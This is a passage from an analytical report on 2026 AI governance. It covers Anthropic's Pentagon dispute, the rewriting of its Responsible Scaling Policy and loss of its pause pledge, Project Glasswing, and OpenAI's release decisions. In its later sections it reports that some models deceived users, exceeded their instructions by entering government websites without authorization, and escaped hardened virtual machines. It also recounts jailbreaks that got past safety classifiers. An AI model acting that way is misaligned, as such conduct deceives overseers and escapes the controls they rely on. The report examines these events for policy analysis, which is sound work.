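The two courts also disagreed about the government's motive. The Washington majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. The courts were reviewing separate designations under separate laws, so neither ruling cancels the other.

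The hidden restriction in Fable 5 lends some support to the Pentagon's concern. The restriction cannot have prompted the designation, which came three months earlier, but it showed that Anthropic could weaken a model for a chosen class of requests without users noticing. A military planner would reasonably want a guarantee against that. The two prohibited uses did not pose this problem, because Anthropic had stated them openly and the Pentagon could plan around them.

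Other developers, including those that accept "any lawful use", can also train refusals into their models, so if the risk is the ability to restrict a model, they pose it too. Anthropic differed in that it had declared what it would refuse and would not back down. The public will believe a developer's promise to forbid a use only if the developer can enforce it, but the military may regard the means of enforcement as a threat.

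Accepting "any lawful use" is itself a precommitment. The developer gives up the right to refuse uses that nobody has yet imagined and that the law may not yet address. If the developer later discovered that its model often mistook ambulances for military trucks, it would need some other ground for stopping the military from using the model to select targets. The Pentagon faces the opposite danger, that in an emergency it might need something the contract forbids. A promise not to alter a model already in service without notice would reduce the Pentagon's uncertainty, but it would not settle who decides in either case.

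On October 13, Anthropic asked the panel or the full court to rehear the case. As of November 20, the September ruling still stood. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, considered a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

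## Anthropic's pause pledge, from its adoption in 2023 to its removal in 2026

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic withdrew the best-known promise in its safety policy, a 2023 pledge to stop training or releasing models if its safeguards fell behind their capabilities. That same day, Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept "any lawful use". The timing was probably a coincidence, because Anthropic's staff had been discussing the policy change for about a year. Still, in the same week, the company gave up a pledge that could have forced it to stop developing its main product but kept two usage restrictions that lost it the Pentagon's business.

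### How the pledge worked

The pledge was part of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which Anthropic adopted in September 2023. Scaling means training models with more computing power, which tends to make them more capable. At the time, most language models could do little except chat, and Anthropic wanted a policy for dangers that did not exist yet but might emerge quickly. When Anthropic (2026) announced the policy's third version, it described the original design as a set of "if-then" commitments.

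The "if" was a capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. The "then" was a group of safeguards called an AI Safety Level (ASL). If tests showed that a new model had reached the biological threshold, Anthropic would have to wait until its ASL-3 safeguards, which protect against misuse and theft of the model's weights, were ready. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes the key passage from the policy's first version, in which Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures.

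The pledge only works if the developer notices a dangerous ability in time. Anthropic therefore planned to repeat its tests every three months and to leave a sixfold margin of scaling between its current models and the next threshold. A year later, it found that nobody could reliably predict such a margin. Version 2.0, in October 2024, dropped the fixed margin and extended the interval to six months. In its record of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) also admitted a few lapses from that first year, including a round of tests that finished three days late.

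Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. It hoped to define them once it knew more, and expected that governments would by then be helping with safeguards too difficult for one company. The pledge was therefore vaguest about the most capable models, for which a pause was most likely.

Holden Karnofsky developed the general idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he writes that he wanted to make companies build safeguards sooner, try out practices that governments might later require, and bring people closer to agreement about the risks. He never saw a pause as the main purpose. A company that had publicly named a safeguard as necessary would work harder to build it, even if it never had to pause, because missing it would be embarrassing. Karnofsky joined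 Anthropic full time in January 2025 and led the rewrite that removed the pledge.

### The escape clauses

Supporters of scaling policies knew that a careful developer might stop while a reckless one carried on. METR's 2023 introduction to these policies, which Karnofsky quotes, suggested letting a developer continue if it believed that its rivals' scaling posed unacceptable risks and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would then have to tell its employees, board and governments that it was using this exception and that its own scaling was "no longer safe".

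The first version of Anthropic's pledge contained a much narrower exception. It applied only in an "extreme emergency", according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI. Anthropic gave the example of a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent it.

Version 2 made the exception far easier to use. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protection and in a way that seriously endangered the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic's own models would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its safeguards, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk, including that from its own systems, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

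OpenAI added a similar clause to its scaling policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. The clause allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also committed to keeping its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

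The main deterrent to using these clauses was having to admit to a government that one's product was unsafe. METR evidently expected this to be a strong deterrent, since few companies want to make such an admission. Karnofsky now doubts it, because he expects that in the political climate of 2026 nobody would have been alarmed, and that other developers would have learned that they could discard such commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. If he is right, the admission was not embarrassing enough to discourage misuse of the clause.

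None of these clauses required an outsider to confirm that the condition had been met. This is a particular weakness when the condition concerns a rival, because a developer usually knows little about its rivals' safeguards and has a commercial reason to assume they are inadequate.

### What Anthropic built because of the pledge

The clearest success was protection against biological misuse. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, including classifiers that block dangerous questions and answers about biological and chemical weapons. Karnofsky believes that the models would not have become as hard to jailbreak without something like the RSP. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of the RSP.

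He thinks coordination mattered even more than the research. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the systems that serve customers and keep them fast and cheap. Other staff had to handle complaints about false alarms, decide which customers deserved exemptions, and get the cloud companies that sell Claude to apply the same rules. These people had different managers and priorities, but a published requirement gave them a common goal. An executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, followed the many decisions that affected the requirement.

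Anthropic also published a report explaining why it believed it met the standard. Employees later used the report as an informal check. When someone proposed weakening a classifier or granting an exemption, a colleague would often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, was less impressed. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, he estimated that anyone could jailbreak any model with about ten hours of effort, a trivial delay for someone building a biological weapon. But the attack he cited involved a chemical weapon, which the strongest protections did not cover at the time. One of the people behind that attack replied that they had later got past the biological filters too, with about 40 hours of work, and that the vulnerability was then fixed. Another commenter pointed out that monitoring is more likely to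 catch an attacker who has to try many prompts. The classifiers therefore seem to have made attacks harder than Habryka first thought, though perhaps not hard enough to stop a patient and well-funded group.

Karnofsky is unsure that the result justified the effort, but he treats it as proof that a published target can make a company finish safety work that would otherwise have stalled.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's policy, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later drew on the idea. None of this influence depended on Anthropic pausing, which is consistent with Karnofsky's view that the policy's benefits came mostly from public targets.

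### Where the effort went wrong

The results for security were more mixed. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic concentrated on a few measures, mainly limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. Because the weights are very large files, slowing the transfer makes a thief more likely to be caught. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable bet, but he worries that Anthropic neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks, including some unrelated to stealing weights.

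Employees also disagreed about the target. Some believed the standard required protection even against sophisticated technical staff with authorized access to the weights, which Karnofsky thinks was unrealistic in the time available. Others had an easier standard in mind, which he thinks Anthropic probably would have met without the data limits.

The problems grew when Anthropic looked ahead to ASL-4. Its staff generally understood the policy to require security against state-backed hackers once models could greatly accelerate AI research or help national weapons programs. Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky thought the company could be ready in time only by pausing, possibly for years, or by restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. Staff could try approaches that were unlikely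 to work, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

This put the people who assessed the models under "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that a model had not crossed a threshold, because the policy might require the company to stop if they found that it had. Karnofsky does not think that Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he admits that he felt the pressure. A strong incentive can influence even an honest assessor when the judgment is difficult and subjective. In February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out one of the thresholds for automated research and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like.

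### Narrowing the rules before they took effect

Anthropic made smaller changes to the pledge before abandoning it. In March 2025, version 2.1 dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models that needed the level below. The company had found that dangerous abilities did not emerge in neat groups. It still planned ahead, adding new thresholds that would require safeguards beyond ASL-3, but it was no longer bound to finish the plan by a particular point.

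Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on May 14, 2025, shortly before Anthropic activated ASL-3. A footnote narrowed the range of thieves the security standard had to stop. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working for a foreign intelligence service. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders, so Anthropic no longer had to show that it could stop a skilled employee from stealing the weights for personal reasons.

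Anthropic called the revision minor and explained it publicly. The biological threat that concerned it was many people using an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. Few employees could steal the weights anyway. The other relevant threshold covered AI systems that might sabotage the company from within, which does not require theft either.

These reasons are plausible, but Anthropic relaxed a standard in the same month that it had to meet it, and outsiders could not tell whether it had corrected a mistake or would otherwise have fallen short. If it would have fallen short, the pledge required a delay, which the company avoided by editing a footnote. Karnofsky's account of employees disagreeing about insiders suggests that the old wording really was unclear. A developer could avoid the suspicion that it relaxed a standard to escape a delay by finalizing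 the wording some months before the standard applies, or by having an outsider approve late changes.

### Version 3.0

Anthropic introduced its 2025 policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that language with a distinction between what Anthropic would do regardless of its competitors and what it thought the whole industry should do.

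Anthropic's own commitments are fairly modest. It will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons and extend them to more kinds of misuse. As models begin to automate AI research, it will work on new forms of security and keep central records of its development work. AI systems will search these records for suspicious behavior by employees or other AI systems. The recommendations for the industry are much more demanding. At the threshold for automated research, for example, a developer should make a strong argument that even a hostile state could not steal or misuse its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

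Anthropic did retain some conditional promises to delay. These depend on what competitors are doing and mostly cover "highly capable" models, meaning those that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
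| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | Match or exceed their protection, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor is close behind, and its safeguards are weak or unknown | None |

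The last row follows from the others, though the policy does not state it, and it describes the most likely situation. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Version 2 started from strong safeguards and let Anthropic lower them if a rival was careless. As Williams and Freund observe, version 3 starts from weaker safeguards and raises them only if rivals are careful or Anthropic is clearly ahead. This shifts the default from waiting to continuing when the evidence about rivals is poor.

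Two new kinds of document are meant to make up for this. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic describes as ambitious but achievable. The goals are not binding, but the company reports publicly on whether it meets them and will try not to lower one just because it failed to reach it. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. These assess the danger from its models, including some that only its staff use, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August, for example, bases its assessment of misaligned models on eight separate claims and lists ways they could be wrong.

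Part of the old escape clause remains in these reports. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that competitors pose similar risks, it has to explain the comparison and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the directors, must then approve the report. Anthropic still has to acknowledge the danger, but it no longer needs a rival to cross a threshold first.

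### Later versions and the threshold Anthropic reached in November

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April, version 3.1 stated explicitly that the company could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Later that month, version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and gave it a veto over the reviewers. In May, version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons.

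Under version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, Anthropic must disclose if it has removed material from a public Risk Report. But it now shares the complete report with at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance, who receive a copy with minimal cuts. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page, on December 2.

The threshold for automated AI research proved especially hard to define. In version 3.0, it was the point at which a model could achieve in one year as much AI progress as had taken two at the pace of 2018 to 2024. Readers could not tell whether this meant doubling the productivity of researchers or doubling the progress itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that it means the progress, and gives an example. Suppose that in a normal year computing power grows threefold and algorithms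 become three times as efficient:

one normal year: 3 × 3 = 9 times the effective computing power

two normal years in one: 9 × 9 = 81 times.

Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this, since they may still have to wait for computers to run their experiments. Anthropic would also consider the threshold met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It would not consider the threshold met if AI merely kept progress steady while other sources of progress slowed.

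On November 10, Anthropic announced in the prospectus for its planned share sale that it had met this threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it based the finding on its rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

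Under the old policy, a similar finding would probably have required Anthropic to have security against state-backed hackers, which Karnofsky considered unattainable in the time available. Anthropic would then have had to pause, use the escape clause or rewrite the policy in a hurry. Under the new policy, the finding did not automatically trigger a delay. Supporters can cite this as evidence that Anthropic acted just in time, and critics as evidence that it dropped the pledge nine months before it would have mattered.

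### The argument for removing the pledge

Anthropic makes four claims: evidence about dangerous abilities is ambiguous, rivals would not stop, one company cannot build the strongest safeguards alone, and the pledge distorted the company's judgment. Each claim has some support, but they do not all justify the same change.

The best example of ambiguous evidence comes from biology. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer show that the risk is low. But passing a test does not show that the risk is high, because someone who can answer questions about a virus may still fail in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were unclear. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Karnofsky calls this a "grey zone" and expects it to last for years. A company that paused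 as soon as the evidence became ambiguous would have nothing convincing to show others, and he thinks most people would accuse it of raising a false alarm.

This is a good reason not to expect a pause to persuade governments, but a weaker reason not to pause, because a safeguard can be worthwhile before anyone has proved it necessary. Anthropic activated ASL-3 on that basis. Chris Painter of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, also worries that without fixed thresholds, danger may increase gradually and never produce a single moment that sets off an alarm. Habryka draws the opposite lesson from Anthropic's and argues that if tests cannot establish when models become dangerous, governments should limit AI development directly, for example by capping the computing power used in training, instead of waiting for a trigger.

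According to the argument about rivals, a pause would hand the lead to developers who take fewer precautions, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the best models. Karnofsky adds that some companies close behind would treat a pause as an opportunity and find it easier to raise money and recruit staff. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although Amodei had come to favor slowing down.

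How far a pause sets a company back depends on its length. A company six months ahead of its rivals could stop for six weeks to finish a classifier and still be ahead, but it would lose its lead if it stopped for three years to secure itself against foreign intelligence services. The claim is therefore strong against the long pauses that ASL-4 might have required and much weaker against short ones. Mowshowitz also notes that version 2 already covered the case of careless rivals. Version 3 goes further by allowing Anthropic to be the first to cross a threshold, when its model could add a great deal to the danger.

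A commenter on Karnofsky's post, I.M.J. McInnis, objected that Anthropic treats political will as something it cannot influence. McInnis argued that if Anthropic's leaders said loudly that competition was forcing them to abandon precautions, governments might be more willing to restrain everyone. Williams and Freund make the same point more mildly, arguing that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should by its own logic push harder for regulation than it had by then. Karnofsky agrees that companies cannot keep the risks low without regulation, and considers the new policy's openness about this an advantage.

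The evidence on safeguards supports Anthropic's position. The company cites a report by the research organization RAND, which defines five levels of security for model weights. The highest, meant to stop the most capable intelligence services even when stealing the weights is a top priority for them, is "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. Anthropic could have written an easier definition of ASL-4 and declared that it complied, but thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

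Habryka replies that all this was foreseeable. He repeatedly told Anthropic employees that no company could withstand state-backed hackers, and says they dismissed him and told him to defer to the company's security chief. He adds that their confidence misled people who wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. These people assumed that Anthropic could protect its models from Chinese spies, and might otherwise have chosen a different strategy. If so, an unrealistic promise did harm even though Anthropic never had to keep it.

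Karnofsky expects people to write more honest Risk Reports when an unwelcome conclusion does not shut down the company. This claim is the most interesting one for anyone writing a commitment, because it implies that a severe penalty can corrupt the measurement that triggers it. Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 that it had reached the research threshold gives him some support, since the company would have had strong reasons to deny this under the old rules. But it made the announcement in a prospectus, where it also had a duty to warn investors. Five days earlier, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold. Removing the pause may have reduced the pressure on Anthropic's assessors,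 but they and an outside reviewer could still disagree.

METR's review also counts in favor of Risk Reports. METR saw a private version of the report and a large amount of other confidential data, and published its disagreement. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the review, but METR was free to disclose any removals. The policy requires an outside review when a report covers a highly capable model and omits important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one. A review for the Trust may stay private. In other cases, the public depends on Anthropic to arrange a review voluntarily.

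Mowshowitz worries that teams may give a safeguard less attention now that they no longer have to finish it before the next model. Karnofsky answers that few people at Anthropic had ever put the safeguards above everything else, and that the risk of embarrassed leaders and poor performance reviews is still a strong incentive. He compares this to running, where he finishes a race faster when he tries to beat his own record than when he tries to beat the world record.

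The early results of the Roadmap are encouraging. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company built an automated system to search for jailbreaks and judged in October that it had met its goal of matching or beating the outsiders it pays to find them, about three months ahead of schedule. In April, it had finished an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards, two months before it introduced the 30-day rule. But Anthropic chose these goals itself and decided whether it had met them, and it can choose goals that don't interfere with its business. These results show that Anthropic does what it plans to do, but reveal little about what it would do if safety became very expensive.

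Together, the four claims justify dropping an open-ended pause tied to safeguards that no company can build, but they do not show that Anthropic had to drop every duty to pause. It could have promised, for example, to withhold new models whenever its ASL-3 protections stopped working, since those protections are already in place. Williams and Freund find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause even then. Karnofsky answers that he has very little confidence in anyone's ability to write down in advance when a pause would be wise, because so much depends on the evidence and the politics of the moment. That objection is reasonable against a broad rule but less convincing against a narrow one about safeguards that Anthropic understands well.

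### What employees had told people

Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the RSP, but Habryka complains that its employees spoke as if it never would. He writes that they told him more than a dozen times that the RSP would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out, and that he should hold Anthropic to its thresholds. Some told him they were ready to pause if they could not secure the models against state-backed hackers.

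His main evidence is an online exchange with Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic. A critic had said the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the pledge, and accused the critic of not having read the policy. He also cited Anthropic's commitment to define, by the time it reached ASL-3, what would halt scaling beyond that level, which version 2.1 later dropped. Hubinger had predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force a pause.

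After Anthropic removed the pledge, Hubinger maintained that he had only described where the policy set its limits and had never said that those limits would not change. Habryka compared this to a website owner who is asked by a user whether the site might share private messages and replies that the privacy policy clearly forbids it. A week later, the owner changes the policy and shares them. The owner's answer was literally correct, but the user had wanted to know what would happen to the messages.

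The comparison is a little unfair, because the website's owner betrays someone who has already handed over the messages, while Anthropic announced its change before it had built a model that the old policy would have blocked. But people had relied on the pledge in other ways. Mowshowitz argues that it helped Anthropic recruit people who worried about AI, and made many others more willing to accept a company that was building dangerous technology. Some advocates also put years of effort into conditional commitments when they might have campaigned for strict limits, as Habryka had wanted.

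Some Anthropic employees have conceded much of this. Karnofsky accepts that it was easy to get the impression of a binding promise and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". Drake Thomas, another employee, wrote that the company and many of its staff, himself included, showed poor judgment in 2023 and 2024 by presenting the commitments as much more ironclad than they turned out to be. Habryka exempts Karnofsky, whose earlier writing had discussed escape clauses and described government action as the goal. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, conceded less and denied that the company was making "any kind of U-turn".

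The delay in telling outsiders is harder to excuse. Thomas recalls that staff could read early discussion of something like version 3 in January 2025, and Karnofsky began pushing for it the next month. The public learned of it in February 2026. During that year, people applying to Anthropic because of the pledge would not have known that the person responsible for it wanted to remove it. Anthropic could have warned people much earlier that it no longer expected to be able to meet ASL-4, even though a company cannot announce every internal proposal and the board approved this one only shortly before its release.

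### GovAI's three options

Williams and Freund reacted badly to version 3.0 at first but became more favorable as they studied it. They describe three options Anthropic had. It could keep the pledge and pause when its safeguards were late, and probably fall behind. It could keep the pledge and use the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the pledge openly, explain why and offer something in exchange. They prefer the last option because they think honesty about real constraints is better than a promise that nobody will keep.

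Williams and Freund still expect the change to do some harm. They think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because a report of high risk will attract less attention than a broken promise to pause. Other developers may also copy the weaker commitments without the reports. But they are less worried than some critics, partly because they never thought Anthropic would pause.

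Their list also leaves out the option of keeping a smaller pledge. They come close to it when they suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of models above a certain capability. Neither promise depends on what competitors do, and Anthropic could keep both without falling far behind.

Karnofsky also considered holding the new policy in reserve until Anthropic was about to cross a threshold. He rejected this because staff would have had to work towards two incompatible plans, and because abandoning a promise at the last moment sends a worse signal than revising it early. His critics mostly agree with him on this point. Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for announcing the change in advance, which he thought much better than quietly altering the policy just before a release.

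### Whether the change was right and whether Anthropic broke a promise

A commentator quoted by Mowshowitz noticed that critics of version 3.0 tended to talk about duties and promises while its defenders talked about consequences, so many of them were not really disagreeing. Habryka believes both that Anthropic was right to abandon an unworkable policy and that people should hold it accountable for breaking its word. Karnofsky asks readers to judge a revision on its merits and not to presume that a looser commitment is worse.

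Judging each revision on its merits, as Karnofsky asks, is a reasonable way to decide what the policy should contain. But if people judged revisions only that way, a commitment would give them no more assurance than the company's current opinion. Anthropic would keep only the promises it still agreed with, and it would do those things even if it had never promised them. The disapproval that Karnofsky regrets was the main thing that discouraged Anthropic from dropping the pledge, because customers could not sue over it and Anthropic could change it without outside consent.

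Anthropic broke no written rule when it removed the pledge, because it had reserved the right to amend the policy, its board approved the new version, and it published its reasons. But it did break a promise, judged by the ordinary meaning of "commitment" and by what its employees told people who asked. Version 2's exception does not cover the change, because Anthropic did not claim that a rival had crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged in version 3.0 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

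Removing the pledge may therefore have been right and still have damaged Anthropic's credibility. Mowshowitz now wants the company to describe its plans as intentions, and Habryka objected when an employee used the word "committed" about the Risk Reports. The damage may spread to promises unrelated to scaling. For example, a hospital that reads about the pause pledge has a new reason to ask how easily Anthropic could revise its deletion terms.

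Mowshowitz wrote in April that he would publicly admit he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost to itself. On November 30, nine months after it dropped the pledge, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

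## Limits on releases in 2026 that no earlier pledge required

The halt Anthropic announced on November 30 was one of several limits that it and OpenAI placed on their own models in 2026, though no published commitment required them to. In most cases, the company had noticed a danger that its written thresholds did not cover. The earliest limit concerned hacking.

### Hacking in Anthropic's scaling policy

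Anthropic's scaling policy never had a formal capability threshold for cyberattacks. Williams and Freund note that earlier versions listed cyber operations only as an ability under "active assessment". Version 3.0 dropped that listing in February 2026 without explanation. Williams and Freund suggest that the company may have come to think cyberattacks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

Their guess fits Anthropic's narrow use of "catastrophic". The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reserves the word for the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". An attack that closed a country's hospitals for a week might not qualify. The policy has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that might commit sabotage, and one for automated research. It leaves lesser harms to the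 usage policy and other measures, where Anthropic has much more discretion.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On April 7, six weeks after version 3.0, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and declined to make it generally available. A draft blog post had already leaked because of a mistake in the company's publishing system. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Anthropic warned in the draft of a coming wave of models that could exploit software flaws in ways that "far outpace the efforts of defenders".

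In the model's system card, Anthropic attributed the decision to a large increase in capabilities over its previous best model, Opus 4.6, and said the decision did not stem from the requirements of its scaling policy. Readers disagreed about this statement in an online discussion, *anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do i think*. One interpretation was that the policy had failed to restrain a dangerous release. A more sympathetic reader thought Anthropic might have seen a specific threat of a kind the policy does not address. The two readings are compatible, because Anthropic chose not to sell the model to just anyone even though the policy would have allowed it as far as hacking was concerned.

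Anthropic instead set up Project Glasswing, which gave the model to organizations that could use it to find and fix flaws in important software. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and Broadcom. More than 40 other organizations also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. It thought defenders needed a head start because it expected similar abilities to spread before long, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely.

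Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by June 2. The company then extended the project to about 150 more organizations. Some of the flaws may have taken much longer to fix than to find.

Glasswing is a good argument for discretion. A rule drafted in 2023 would probably have told Anthropic to withhold such a model until its safeguards were ready, and defenders would have lost their head start. The rule could have included an exception for defenders, but only if someone had foreseen the problem. With discretion, Anthropic did not have to foresee it. But Anthropic was also largely free to choose who got help first. If the hospital relied on old software that none of the partners maintained, it would have gained little from the project.

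### How a stronger model reached the public

Nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. The model was even more capable, but it came with the cyber classifiers and the 30-day retention rule. Mythos 5 went first to Glasswing partners. Anthropic had therefore made better safeguards the condition for general release, though no threshold in its scaling policy required such safeguards against hacking.

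When Fable 5 returned after the June shutdown, Anthropic also published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, which it was developing with its Glasswing partners. The scale runs from 0 to 4 and combines scores for four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many different tasks it works on
- how easily someone can turn it into a working attack
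- how easily attackers can find it

The first score changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw, but it would rate 0 today because every scanner detects it.

Assessors may raise the final rating above the calculated one if they think the formula underestimates the danger, but they may not lower it. This lets them account for a threat that nobody foresaw without letting a developer excuse itself from an inconvenient result. Assessors who want a low rating can still give low initial scores. Anthropic offered the scale as a common vocabulary for developers and governments, not as a promise to withdraw a model at a certain rating.

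### OpenAI's written threshold for hacking

Unlike Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a category for cybersecurity. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold in this category. Given suitable tools and access, a Critical model can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them largely by itself. OpenAI had earlier warned that Astra might reach this level and ran more tests before deciding. Astra was the first model OpenAI had given this rating, which requires stronger safeguards.

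The written category made OpenAI's decision easier to follow, because OpenAI had to compare Astra with a stated threshold and announce the result. It is harder to tell whether the category changed OpenAI's plan to release Astra with stronger safeguards, because Anthropic had done much the same with Fable 5 three months earlier and kept Mythos Preview from the public before that.

The category would have mattered more if OpenAI had been unable to build the safeguards. OpenAI would then have had to hold Astra back, use its escape clause about careless rivals, or openly break or rewrite its framework. Anthropic could have released Mythos Preview in April without doing any of these things. OpenAI's written threshold gave the public some protection against the company changing its mind, even if the two companies made similar choices.

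### The model OpenAI shelved

Four weeks later, OpenAI held back another model because of how it behaved. On September 28, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people asked without checking with them.

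These faults may have been related to an improvement in the model. According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), it had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behavior. The persistence that helps an agent work through a software bug also makes it more dangerous when a security rule blocks its way.

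OpenAI had already paused training of its most advanced models the week before. It had disclosed that some of its agents exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without authorization, and it promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. By October 23, OpenAI had described how it would resume in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Engineers had built offline environments for training and testing, then had OpenAI's strongest models attack them. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. The pause gave OpenAI time to find weaknesses it might otherwise have discovered during training.

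On the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI also published some of what it had learned as general guidance. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* recommends that developers complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify these practices. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for each stage of a model's life, including isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when employees use a model, and protection against misuse when customers do. OpenAI acknowledged that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

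Outsiders still could not tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short. Jain spoke of "an extremely high bar", but the statements that Ray and NPR quote do not specify how much deception it allows. The timing also makes OpenAI's motives harder to judge. It announced the decision the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when a cautious decision might have helped the company politically. But its annual developer conference was on the same day as that meeting, and a company would not normally cancel a new product the day before such an event.

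### Anthropic's measures of November 30

By September, Amodei had decided that preventing risks was no longer enough without also slowing the improvement of AI models, as he explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His second essay, published on November 30, described three limits that Anthropic had adopted:

- It delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of data.
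- It halted general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.
- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

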